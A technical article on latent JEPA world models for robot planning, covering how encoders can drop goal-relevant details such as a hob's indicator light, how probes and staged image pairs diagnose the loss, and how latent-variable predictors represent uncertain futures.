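# Remedies for goal-relevant detail that latent world models discard

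## Latent world models and why their encoders drop detail

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes. In robotics, it is mainly used to predict the result of an action before the robot takes it. Some world models generate video of the predicted result. Latent world models instead encode each camera image as an array of numbers, predict how a given action will change the array, and compare the prediction with the array for an image of the desired outcome. By design, these arrays omit much of what the camera recorded. Most of the omissions are harmless, but they cause problems when success at the task depends on a missing detail.

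Suppose a kitchen robot has to set a pot on a hob ring. The ring must be off, and the only visible sign of this is a small indicator light beside it. Other people using the hob switch rings on and off at times the robot cannot predict. The robot has a photograph of the finished job, with the pot on the ring and the light dark. If the encoder produces the same array for an image whether the light is lit or dark, the robot's planner cannot tell the safe outcome from the dangerous one. An ordinary, well-motivated training procedure can produce such an encoder.

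### Planning towards a goal image

A latent world model consists of two networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, a vector or set of vectors that represents the observation inside the model. The predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "world model" for just this pair.

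V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control model from Meta, is a good real example (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a model that learns by predicting the latent state of a future or hidden observation instead of its pixels. "AC" means action-conditioned. The researchers first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip, and a predictor estimated the latent states of the hidden patches from the visible ones. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, of about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm.

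In that second stage, the encoder turns each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. An action is a list of seven numbers: the change in the gripper's position (three), in its orientation (three) and in how far it is open (one). The predictor takes in the latent states, arm poses and actions so far and estimates the next latent state. Training reduces the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, between this estimate and the latent state that the encoder computes from the real next frame. A second loss term feeds the predictor's own output back into it for a further step, because errors would otherwise build up quickly when the model predicts several steps ahead.

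To set the robot a task, a person supplies a goal image. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(a₁ … a_T ; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where z is the latent state of the current image, s the pose of the arm, P(…) the latent state that the predictor expects after the actions a₁ to a_T, and z_g the latent state of the goal image. This quantity is the goal distance. Assran and colleagues search for good actions with the cross-entropy method, which is a form of organised guessing. The planner draws many candidate action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the predictor on each one and computes its goal distance. It keeps the few candidates with the smallest distances, moves the distribution's mean and spread to match them, and draws again. After several rounds the mean of the distribution is the plan. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture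 and plans afresh.

In one set of trials, the planner drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 candidate futures for a single movement. The method worked reasonably well on robot arms in two laboratories that contributed no training data. The robot reached a target position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%, but these longer tasks also required two intermediate goal images. Terver and colleagues compared several planners across this family of models and found that the cross-entropy method worked best overall and that the L2 distance consistently did better than the L1. Planners that followed the gradient of the goal distance did well on some simple arm tasks but got stuck on navigation.

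The kitchen robot's planner has only z_g to represent the goal, and z_g holds only what the encoder kept from the goal image. The planner never compares a predicted image with the goal image. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the capabilities of such a model are limited by the state information in its latent space.

### The training loss and collapse

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the JEPA loss in a general form:

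L = E ‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λ R(f(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the observation at time t, f is the encoder, g is the predictor, and E is an average over pairs of consecutive observations. In a model for planning, g also takes the action as input. The first term is the prediction error. The second term, R, is a regulariser with weight λ, included because the first term alone has a useless solution.

The encoder produces both the input of the prediction and its target. If it gives every observation the same latent state, the predictor can reach zero error by repeating that state. Giving all observations the same or nearly the same latent state is called collapse. A network that predicts pixels from a single input cannot fail this way, because its targets, the pixels of the next frame, are fixed. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists two standard guards against collapse. The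 first is to compute the targets with a slowly moving average of the encoder's weights. V-JEPA 2 relies on this in its first stage, and also stops the training signal from flowing back through the target. The second is an anti-collapse regulariser, a training term that forces latent states to vary.

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) is a well-known regulariser of this kind. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on lectures by Yann LeCun, describes how it applies to a batch of latent states. One term penalises any component that varies too little across the batch, so a constant encoder incurs a heavy penalty. Another pushes the covariance between each pair of components towards zero, so that the components do not all carry the same information.

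But these terms only require that the components vary and differ from one another, and don't specify which features of the scene they should record. Suppose one component of the latent state records the hob light, as +1 for lit and −1 for dark, and suppose the time step is long enough, and the cooks busy enough, that the light at the next step is a coin toss. The predictor's best output is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. If the encoder instead uses this component for something predictable, such as the position of a pan that nobody is touching, scaled to have the same variance, the regulariser's penalty stays the same and the prediction error falls by almost 1. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the light. This is selective omission, the loss of one feature from an otherwise rich latent state. It is a different failure from collapse, and guarding against collapse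 does not prevent it.

By the same arithmetic, the danger is smaller when the light is easier to predict. If the light flips with probability p between one step and the next, the smallest achievable error is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.04 at p = 0.01, so keeping a light that changes once in a hundred steps adds very little error. A model that processes four frames a second may therefore retain a light that a model with half-minute steps would drop. Masked training of the V-JEPA 2 kind has a similar problem, because the light is unpredictable if the mask covers it and nothing in the visible patches reveals its state.

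Nor is it always right to judge a feature by its own predictability. Levy and colleagues argue that the loss selects sets of features. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps, among all the sets S that fit the latent state, one with the greatest mutual information

I(Yₜ(S) ; Yₜ₊₁(S))

where Yₜ(S) stands for the joint values of the features in S at time t. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells about another. Their example is a traffic light with a cyclist waiting at it. Nobody can predict the light's next colour, but its present colour helps to predict whether the cyclist will move, so an encoder that keeps the cyclist has a reason to keep the light too. In their experiments, on deliberately simple image sequences, an unpredictable feature did become easier to recover from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting others.

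By this reasoning, the encoder might keep the hob's light if a pan of water stood on the ring, because a lit light would predict steam later. But when the ring is empty, as it is when the robot arrives with its pot, nothing else in the picture depends on the light. Levy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pendharkar in which a cue of this sort, random and with no visible effects, could barely be recovered from the latent state, even though it determined which action earned a reward.

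An encoder can drop detail even without randomness. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes scenes in which the robot's actions change only a small part of the picture. In these scenes, an encoder met the prediction objective while discarding both the pusher and the objects it was meant to push.

### LeCun's case for abstraction

Researchers accept this risk because predicting pixels looks worse. LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, makes the fullest case for this view in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He starts by observing that nobody can predict every pixel of a future video. Details such as the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond can't be predicted accurately over long periods, and trying to do so takes enormous resources. A model that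 outputs pixels has to try anyway, but a model that predicts latent states can skip these details if its encoder has already removed them.

LeCun's recipe has four criteria. The latent states of the present and future observations should each carry as much information as possible about their own observation. The future state should be easy to predict from the present one. If the predictor also receives a latent variable to help it, that variable should carry as little information as possible. The first two criteria conflict with the third. In LeCun's account, training settles on a compromise between completeness and predictability, and the design of the encoder and predictor implicitly determines what gets left out.

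This leaves two ways to handle what the model cannot predict. The encoder can give the same latent state to all observations that differ only in unpredictable details, which LeCun calls invariance. Or the predictor can take a latent variable, an extra input, separate from the latent state, that selects one of several possible outcomes. He illustrates both with a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The latent states record the car's position, orientation and speed before and after the fork. The encoder drops the trees along the road through invariance. Which branch the car takes is also unpredictable, but a binary latent variable represents it, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A generative model, which outputs the image itself, can only use latent variables to handle what it cannot predict, and LeCun gives this as his reason for advising against such models.

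What abstraction is supposed to buy is efficiency, and the word covers four separate things.

A latent world model takes less compute to train because it needs no network for drawing images and uses no capacity on learning to draw details such as leaves. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the image-based forerunner of V-JEPA is substantially more computationally efficient than rival methods that fill in missing pixels or learn by contrasting pairs of images.

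The second is a smaller latent state that is easier to predict. It is smaller in that it holds less hard-to-predict content, though it can contain more numbers than the input. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the latent state has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, while the colour image it comes from has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608. Reducing hard-to-predict content matters more the further ahead a model predicts. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) reports a goal-reaching experiment with noise added to the observations, in which the advantage of predicting latent states over predicting the inputs grew with the noise level and the number of planning steps.

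The third advantage is faster planning. A planner may try thousands of candidate futures for each movement, and running each one through a predictor once is much faster than generating a video clip of it. Assran and colleagues measured seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC and minutes per action for a video generator.

The fourth is that training needs no labels. The video for the first stage of V-JEPA 2 needed no annotation, and the second stage used no information about rewards, the task being attempted or whether the attempt had succeeded. The second stage did need the arm's own readings of its pose, which robots routinely log. Such models can learn from internet video only because they don't need labels, but this also means that nothing in the training marks a hob light as more important than a leaf.

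### Unpredictable and irrelevant

LeCun's argument is sound for leaves but not as a general rule, because a detail that cannot be predicted may still matter. The two ideas are very close together in his text. He writes that the encoder eliminates "irrelevant details" to make the latent states more predictable, and two sentences later that the encoder eliminates "unpredictable details" or the latent variable absorbs them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the problem as preserving important details while ignoring irrelevant ones, and presents JEPA as a key part of the solution. The 2026 survey still pairs the two ideas, saying that the model learns which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", although the loss has a term for predictability and none for relevance.

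LeCun considered this problem. He writes that which aspects of the world are relevant depends on the task, and his larger design includes a module that adjusts perception to the task. He also says it would be useful to bias a JEPA towards information that matters for a class of tasks, and suggests training it to predict some known relevant variables as well. But these are additions to the basic loss, so a model trained on that loss alone does not have them.

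A feature's relevance is defined independently of its predictability. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) studies a small simulated world with an agent, a key and a door. It measures each feature's relevance by changing that feature alone and calculating how much the best achievable outcome changes on average. The resulting weights are "a property of the task rather than of the world". By this measure, the pattern of the kitchen tiles has zero relevance, although it is perfectly predictable. The hob light scores high when the robot is holding the pot over the ring and must either lower it or wait. The same light would count for little if the robot's job were to wipe the worktop.

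Kim (2026) states as a proposition in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a latent state can be sufficient for prediction without being sufficient for control. Two situations may produce the same forecast of future observations but require different actions. The coin-toss light is an example. Its present state doesn't help predict later images, so a latent state that omits it forecasts them just as well, but the right action with the pot still depends on it. The noise experiment in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* doesn't test this case, because its noise was independent of the objective by construction. It shows the benefit of abstraction when the unpredictable part of the scene is irrelevant.

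The consequence for planning is easy to write down. Let the encoder be blind to the light, so that

f(pot on ring, light dark) = f(pot on ring, light lit)

The left-hand side is z_g, the latent state of the goal image, and the right-hand side is the latent state of a pot on a hot ring. Under any distance measure, both outcomes are at distance zero from the goal, so they satisfy the planner's criterion equally well and it may produce either one. Taking a new picture after every movement corrects many prediction errors but not this one, because the new picture passes through the same encoder.

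In milder cases, an encoder may keep the light but record it only in the grid cell that covers it, one of 256 in a model like V-JEPA 2-AC. A light in the wrong state would then add to the goal distance, but perhaps less than a pot standing slightly off-centre, so the planner could accept the wrong light in exchange for a better-centred pot.

Keeping the light in the latent state would not solve the whole problem either. If the light is equally likely to be lit or dark next, a predictor that outputs a single vector and is trained with squared-error loss does best by predicting the average, which is equally far from both outcomes. But once the camera has seen the light's actual state, an encoder that keeps the light gives different distances for lit and dark. An encoder that drops the light cannot do even this, and the usual metrics don't reveal the problem. The prediction loss is low, partly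 because the light is gone, and the goal distance shrinks as it should. If the light happens to be off nine times in ten, a robot that does everything else correctly will succeed nine times in ten, and its failures will look like bad luck.

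## Testing whether a needed detail has been lost

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot fails because its model has lost the light or because it moves poorly, so an engineer has to test the model for the light directly. It also matters where the light is lost, because a detail can fail to affect the planner's choices for three reasons. The encoder may omit the detail. The encoder may keep it but the predictor may lose it, so it is missing from the predicted states that the planner compares with the goal. Or both networks may keep it, but it changes the goal distance so little that other differences outweigh it.

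The test has five steps: list the details the goal depends on, collect pairs of scenes that differ in only one of them, probe the encoder's output, probe predicted states after several steps, and compare goal distances within each pair. A probe is a small model trained on frozen latent states to read one feature from them. Together, the results identify the fault and the part of the system that needs work.

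| Fault | Probe on encoder's output | Probe on predicted states | Goal distances within a pair | What needs work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder omits the detail | Fails | Fails | Nearly equal | Encoder training, or a test of success outside the latent state |
| Predictor loses the detail | Works | Fails | Different for real images, nearly equal for predicted states | Predictor |
| Detail has too little weight | Works | Works | Different, but by less than for harmless changes | Distance measure or choice of goal image |

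### Listing the details and staging the pairs

The list should start from the rule that decides success, including its tolerances. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, count a simulated block-stacking attempt as successful only if the block ends less than 4 cm from its goal position and the robot's hand ends less than 2 cm from its own goal position. The tolerance determines how precisely the latent state has to record each item. For the kitchen robot, the list might require that the pot is within 2 cm of the ring's centre, the pot is upright and the light is off.

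An item can be lost before the image reaches the encoder, so a person should try to judge each item from the image at the size the encoder receives. If the camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and the encoder takes 256, a light 4 pixels across shrinks to less than one pixel, and no change to the training can recover it. Hara and Suzuki found a subtler case in a simulated two-joint arm. Its recorded joint angles could differ by a full turn for the same visible pose, so no encoder could have recovered them from the image.

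The next step is to take pairs of photographs. For the hob, an engineer fixes the camera, photographs the pot on the ring with the light off, then switches the ring on and immediately takes a second photograph. A third, taken with nothing changed, shows how much the latent state varies from camera noise alone. The engineer then repeats the set with the pot in other places, with other pans and at other times of day.

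Simulators make this easier. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, positioned a robot arm and an object independently, in 30 arrangements for each of eleven tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a more exhaustive test, in which researchers rendered a ball at every legal position in an environment and compared each encoded image with the encoded goal image. Neither test uses the predictor, so prediction errors can't affect the results.

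### Probing the encoder's output

The quickest test is to compare the two latent states in a pair directly, without a probe. If they differ by no more than the latent states of two photographs of an unchanged scene, the encoder omits the light. If they differ by more, they carry some information about the light, and a probe shows whether they do so consistently. The probe is usually linear, using logistic regression for a yes-or-no feature and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, for a position. The engineer trains it on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest, keeping both members of each pair in the same set.

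A probe's score is meaningful only in comparison with guessing. On 100 test photographs, half of them lit, random guessing will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so a score of 56% is not evidence that the probe has found the detail. For a position, the natural baseline is to guess the same point every time. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* reports tests of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA world model that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, on scenes in which a small disc pushes small objects. A probe located the disc with an error of 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, while always guessing the disc's mean position gives an error of about 165. After the researchers changed the training, the same kind of probe had an error of 8.5 pixels, so the type of probe was not the cause of the earlier error.

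A latent state can also keep a detail but record it too imprecisely for the task. In Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, a linear probe read the hand's position from LeWM's latent state with a median error of 3.2 cm, but the tolerance was 2 cm. For three large pretrained encoders, the median error was at least 2.1 cm, and V-JEPA 2 had the largest at 4.02 cm. These latent states record roughly where the hand is, but not precisely enough to distinguish a success from a near miss.

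Some predictors receive extra inputs. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor, for example, receives the pose of the robot arm. Levy and colleagues point out that in such models, a failed probe on the latent state doesn't prove that the predictor lacks the feature, which may be recoverable from the latent state and the extra input together. But the extra input doesn't help a planner measure the distance to the goal if it compares only latent states.

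### Pendharkar's controlled study of omission

A probe can show that an encoder dropped a feature without showing why. The network might be too small, or the feature too faint. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tried to isolate the training objective as the cause.

Each image in the study has one yes-or-no feature, and Pendharkar varies two of its properties independently, which gives four kinds of feature. The feature is controllable if the agent's action changes it and exogenous if it changes regardless of what the agent does. It is relevant if it determines the reward. The hob light would be exogenous and relevant. Earlier researchers had identified this combination as a risk but, to Pendharkar's knowledge, had not measured it in isolation.

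In the main environment, each image is 12 by 12 greyscale pixels. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows the feature. The rest is a pattern of waves that advances by a fixed rule at every step, so a predictive model has plenty to learn from it. When the feature is relevant, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the feature's current value.

Pendharkar's "predictability knob" sets the probability that an exogenous feature keeps its value from one step to the next. At 0.5, each value is a fresh coin toss, and at 1.0 the feature never changes. The reward rule is the same at every setting, so if an encoder keeps the feature at 1.0 but drops it at 0.5, the cause can't be that the feature is irrelevant to the reward.

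Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with six objectives:

- Reconstruction redraws the image from the latent state.
- Plain JEPA predicts the next latent state, with a VICReg-style regulariser.
- Action-conditioned JEPA also gives the predictor the agent's action.
- Controllability-based JEPA adds a network that infers the action from the latent states.
- The inverse-dynamics objective also relies on inferring the action, and Pendharkar ran it with two ways of choosing actions.
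- Reward grounding trains the encoder so that the latent state predicts the reward.

A seventh encoder, trained on the feature's true value, served as an upper bound.

Three measures describe the result. The accuracy of a linear probe is the main one, with 0.50 as chance, and Pendharkar counts a feature as retained from 0.75. The second is an estimate of the mutual information between latent state and feature, which can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats for a yes-or-no feature. A small nonlinear network produces this estimate, so it can pick up traces that a linear probe would miss. The third is effective rank:

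exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of latent states, divided by the sum of all of them. It is roughly the number of directions in which the latent states vary. A low value would suggest collapse, and a high value together with a failed probe indicates selective omission.

With the knob at 0.5 and random actions, plain JEPA scored 0.51 on the exogenous, relevant feature, with mutual information of 0.00 nats. The other three reward-free predictive objectives scored 0.52. Reconstruction and reward grounding both scored 1.00, with 0.69 nats. The encoders that dropped the feature had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so their latent states still held a lot of other content. In a single run, Pendharkar also measured the gap between the average latent states for the feature's two values, scaled by their spread. The gap was about 2.0 for reconstruction but 0.105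 for plain JEPA, although bisimulation, a theory of which states a controller must keep apart, requires a clear separation.

The full set of probe accuracies covers all four kinds of feature. For this set, the inverse-dynamics encoder learned from an agent that mostly took the best action.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
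|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, mostly best actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Reward grounding | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the true value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

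Reconstruction kept all the features, including the two irrelevant ones, while reward grounding kept only the two relevant ones. Inverse dynamics scored 1.00 on the exogenous, relevant feature because the best action in this environment equals that feature, so an encoder that learns to infer the best action is in effect learning from labels. With random actions, the score fell to 0.52. For the kitchen robot, this suggests that recordings of a careful cook, who lowers a pot only onto a ring that is off, could teach an encoder something about the light that random movements could not.

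The plain and action-conditioned JEPA rows fit Pendharkar's account less well. Pendharkar states in the introduction that every objective keeps a controllable, relevant feature, but both encoders were at chance on it. Plain JEPA doesn't see the action that flips the feature, which could explain its result. The action-conditioned predictor receives both the latent state and the action, which together determine the next value, yet its encoder still dropped the feature. Something besides unpredictability must have contributed. Perhaps keeping the patch brings no benefit until the predictor has learned how patch and action combine, but the study doesn't test this. The 0.67 for the controllability-based variant reflects one training run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance.

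The knob sweep is more direct evidence that unpredictability is a cause. In a second environment, with 32 by 32 pixel images, plain JEPA retained the feature perfectly when it never changed and scored 0.61 ± 0.13 when it was a coin toss. Reconstruction stayed at 1.00 throughout. The appendix gives figures only for the two ends of the knob, and most real indicator lights fall between them. The 0.61 also differs from the 0.52 that Pendharkar reports elsewhere for the same environment and setting, but with three training runs and a spread of 0.13, one lucky run could explain the difference.

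A larger latent state did not preserve the feature. When Pendharkar increased its size from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, plain JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. A small number of reward labels did preserve it. Of the 20,000 training transitions, labelling 1% with rewards gave an accuracy of 0.72, labelling 2% (400 transitions) gave 0.77, just over the threshold, and labelling 5% gave 1.00. This environment is an easy case for reward grounding, though, because the action and the reward together reveal the feature exactly. A robot that learns only at the end of a long task whether it succeeded gets far less information from each label.

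Pendharkar repeated the main comparison in a simple gridworld, where plain JEPA again scored 0.51 and reward grounding 1.00. The effective rank there was only about 3, below the 5 that Pendharkar requires before calling a result selective omission. However, reconstruction kept the feature perfectly at a rank of 3.3, so low rank alone doesn't explain the loss.

Every result comes from small synthetic images and three training runs per condition. The study includes no large pretrained model, robot or planner, and none of the six objectives uses a latent variable. Pendharkar claims only that the failure exists and does not estimate how often it occurs in natural video.

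### Probing predicted states

If the encoder keeps the detail, the next suspect is the predictor. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found a neat way to measure its share of the damage. They returned a simulator to the same starting state 300 times and ran a different sequence of actions each time. They then scored every sequence twice:

P = d(predicted final state, z_g)

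E = d(encoded real final image, z_g)

Here d is the model's own distance measure and z_g is the encoded goal image. Finally, they checked how well each score ranked the 300 outcomes by true physical distance from the goal. If E ranks them well but P ranks them badly, the problem is in the predictor. If both rank them badly, the problem is in the encoder or the distance measure, and probing the encoder's output shows which.

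On a simulated two-joint arm, LeWM's rank correlation with the truth was 0.464 for P and 0.975 for E, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none. On PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block, it was 0.193 for P and 0.631 for E. On a cube-moving task, both scores were close to useless for LeWM and for the four other model families that Min and colleagues tried. These figures come from 64 starting states per task. *PhyLatent* (2026) applies the same comparison to single failed episodes by restoring the simulator to the moment when the planner made its choice, which helps to trace the cause of a particular failure.

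The comparison of P and E concerns the whole scene. To follow one detail, an engineer needs a probe on predicted states, and the choice of training states matters. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) fits one ridge probe to states predicted at five distances into the future. Such a probe shows whether the detail is present in the predicted states. But the planner compares a predicted state with an encoded goal image, so the detail also has to be in the same form in both. Hara and Suzuki therefore apply one linear readout to the encoder's output and the predictor's.

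Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, shows how much predicted states can differ from encoded ones. Singh trained a small network on encoded frames to estimate how many steps separate two states. When the network was applied to predicted states, its error grew by 3% with one LeWM checkpoint and by 74% with another. Training on both encoded and predicted states cut the 74% increase to 11%, so the predicted states still contained most of the information in a changed form.

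An exogenous feature needs a fairer standard than perfect accuracy. Suppose the hob light flips with probability p at each step, where p is at most one half. Even a perfect predictor that knows the light's present state can name its state k steps later with a probability of only

½ (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ)

The ceiling on the probe's accuracy is about 91% for p = 0.01 after ten steps, and 50% for p = 0.5 after a single step. If the probe reaches this ceiling, the predictor has lost nothing, and further training of the same kind of predictor won't help.

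### Comparing goal distances

A detail can pass both probes and still have no influence on the plan. The final test takes the pairs and asks how much the detail moves the goal distance, compared with a change that doesn't matter. For the hob, the engineer would compute

d(pot 1 cm off-centre, light dark) / d(pot centred, light lit)

with both distances measured from the goal image. A ratio above 1 means that the planner would accept a lit ring to correct a harmless centimetre.

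Sakib and colleagues measured this kind of ratio, which they call an exchange rate, for robot arms. They divided the change in distance when only the hand moves by 5 cm by the change when only the object is off target by its success threshold. With JEPA-WM, a released planner that uses the pretrained image encoder DINOv2, the ratio was between 2.6 and 14 on all nine tasks that involve an object. The planner therefore reduces the distance more by correcting a small error in the hand's position than by finishing the task. V-JEPA 2's encoder had the same bias. Raw pixels also had it, with ratios of up to 35, so abstraction alone doesn't create the problem. The part of the image that shows the robot covers about half the frame but accounts for 72 to 79% of the squared distance.

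A linear probe located the object to well within the success threshold, so the encoder was not at fault. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the predictor with an exact copy of the simulator, the planner still solved none of 72 episodes that involved an object. With the simulator still in place, they trained a new cost, which scored the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards, and average success rose to 68%. But when they put the learned predictor back, success fell to nearly zero. The predictor's fault became visible only after they had fixed the cost, so it is worth running the whole procedure again after each fix.

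Singh found a similar gap between what the encoder keeps and what the distance measures. In TwoRoom, a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWM's latent state almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but the squared latent distance between two states had a correlation of only 0.43 with their true distance. When Singh replaced the planner's cost function with the learned estimate of steps between states, leaving both networks unchanged, successes on distant goals rose from 13 to 49 out of 50 trials. Singh tested only one environment, with one training run per model, but You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, diagnosed the same fault in the same environment. For one goal they examined in detail, latent distance ranked positions accurately within 12 pixels of the goal (rank correlation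 0.91) but not across the rooms as a whole (−0.17). Their replacement for the distance kept its advantage when they used a simulator instead of the predictor.

Because these distance failures affect the whole scene, the goal distance may be unreliable for every detail when the scene is far from the goal. The engineer should therefore measure the light's weight in scenes where the rest of the goal is met or nearly met.

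A planner may also fail when the model has none of these faults, because it never tries the right actions. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates cases where the goal distance ranks a wrong action first from cases where it would rank the right action first but the optimiser never samples it. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the real environment and kept the encoder, the goal distance and the number of candidates the same. Results barely improved, and on one task they were worse than with the learned model. For the kitchen robot, the engineer can add a known good plan, such as waiting for the light to go dark, to the planner's candidates. If the planner then picks that plan, the search caused the original failure.

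### How probes mislead

Ordinary footage contains many correlated features. If the light is lit mostly when somebody is cooking, a probe can score well by detecting the cook, and the engineer will conclude that the encoder keeps the light. Staged pairs prevent this because the cook is present in both photographs or in neither, so at least the test set has to include them. A probe that scores 90% on ordinary footage and 50% on staged pairs is detecting something other than the light. A high score can also be misleading when one state is much more common than the other. If the light is dark nine times in ten, a probe that always outputs "dark" is right 90% of the time.

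A linear probe can also be too weak, because it misses a feature that the encoder records only in combination with others. In Pendharkar's gridworld, the controllability-based encoder scored 0.52 on the linear probe but had an estimated 0.11 nats of mutual information with the feature, out of a possible 0.69. The uncertainty on that estimate was almost as large (± 0.09), so it only hints that the encoder kept the feature. Averaging causes a similar problem in models that keep a grid of vectors. A light that affects one cell of 256 almost vanishes from the mean of the grid, so the probe should be applied to each cell separately before concluding that the light is missing.

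The opposite danger comes from a probe so flexible that it does the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes of language models. They train a second probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one:

selectivity = accuracy on the real feature − accuracy on the random labels

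The check can change a conclusion. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), also about language models, nonlinear probes seemed to find an object's colour in six cases, but in all six, probes trained on random control labels did as well or better. For photographs, each random label has to be assigned to something that recurs in the test set, such as the kitchen or the recording session. If every photograph is new and has its own random label, the probe has nothing to memorise, so the check always passes.

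It also helps to compare the trained encoder with one that has random weights. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can decode a good deal even from random features, so a decent score on the trained encoder may have nothing to do with training. The comparison is more informative for a suspected omission, because if a probe can decode the light from the untrained encoder but not from the trained one, then training removed it.

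Even a sound probe shows only whether information is present. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a model may not use a feature that a probe can decode. Hara and Suzuki saw this in practice when they trained one version of LeWM to record the position of the block but not of the hand. A probe then read the hand's position from the predicted final state more accurately than in the original model, but success in trials that only required moving the hand fell by almost 8 percentage points, from 44.8%. They don't know the mechanism, and they judge their changes to the training by the success rate on an identical set of trials.

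## Latent variables for outcomes that cannot be predicted

If a probe finds the hob light in the encoder's output but not in the predicted states, the predictor needs to be improved. A likely reason for the failure is that it can output only one future. LeCun's remedy is to add a latent variable that selects among several possible futures. More recent models represent several futures with mixtures of probability distributions or with flow matching, which turns random noise into possible futures. Any of these methods can represent a light that may be on or off a moment from now. However, a short calculation shows that none of them makes the encoder keep information about the light that it would otherwise discard.

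### Why one prediction becomes an average

For the coin-toss light, a deterministic predictor's best output was 0, the average of lit and dark. The same holds at other odds. If the light will be lit (+1) with probability q and dark (−1) otherwise, the expected squared error of an output c is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)(1 + c)²

which is smallest at c = 2q − 1, again the average. Unless the outcome is certain, the encoder never produces this value for a real image.

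*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives a more physical example. A robot approaching an obstacle may pass it on the left or on the right, for reasons the camera can't see. The average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. A predictor that outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with an adjustable width does slightly better, because a wide distribution shows that the outcome is uncertain. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so it still puts much of its probability between the two routes.

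### Representing several futures

A latent-variable predictor takes in the current latent state, the action and an extra input u. During training, a second network receives the next observation and supplies a value of u, so that the predictor can output the future that actually occurred. During planning there is no next observation yet. The planner therefore draws u at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and each draw gives one possible future. A standard training loss is

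L = E[ ‖g(f(xₜ), aₜ, u) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + β KL(q(u | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) ‖ p(u)) ] + λR

where aₜ is the action, q is the distribution of u that the second network outputs, p is the prior and R is the anti-collapse regulariser. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from the prior. Averaged over the data, it limits how much u can reveal about the next observation, so this term is an information penalty with weight β. Without it, u could carry the entire next latent state, and the predictor could copy it out and ignore the action. The training error would be zero, but random draws of u during planning would produce futures unrelated to what the robot did.

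A mixture density network lists the possible futures explicitly. It outputs K Gaussians, each with a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a probability πₖ, and training minimises

−ln Σₖ πₖ N(z′; μₖ, Σₖ)

where z′ is the real next latent state. Huang's MDN-VJEPA is a JEPA with such a predictor. For the hob light, two components are enough.

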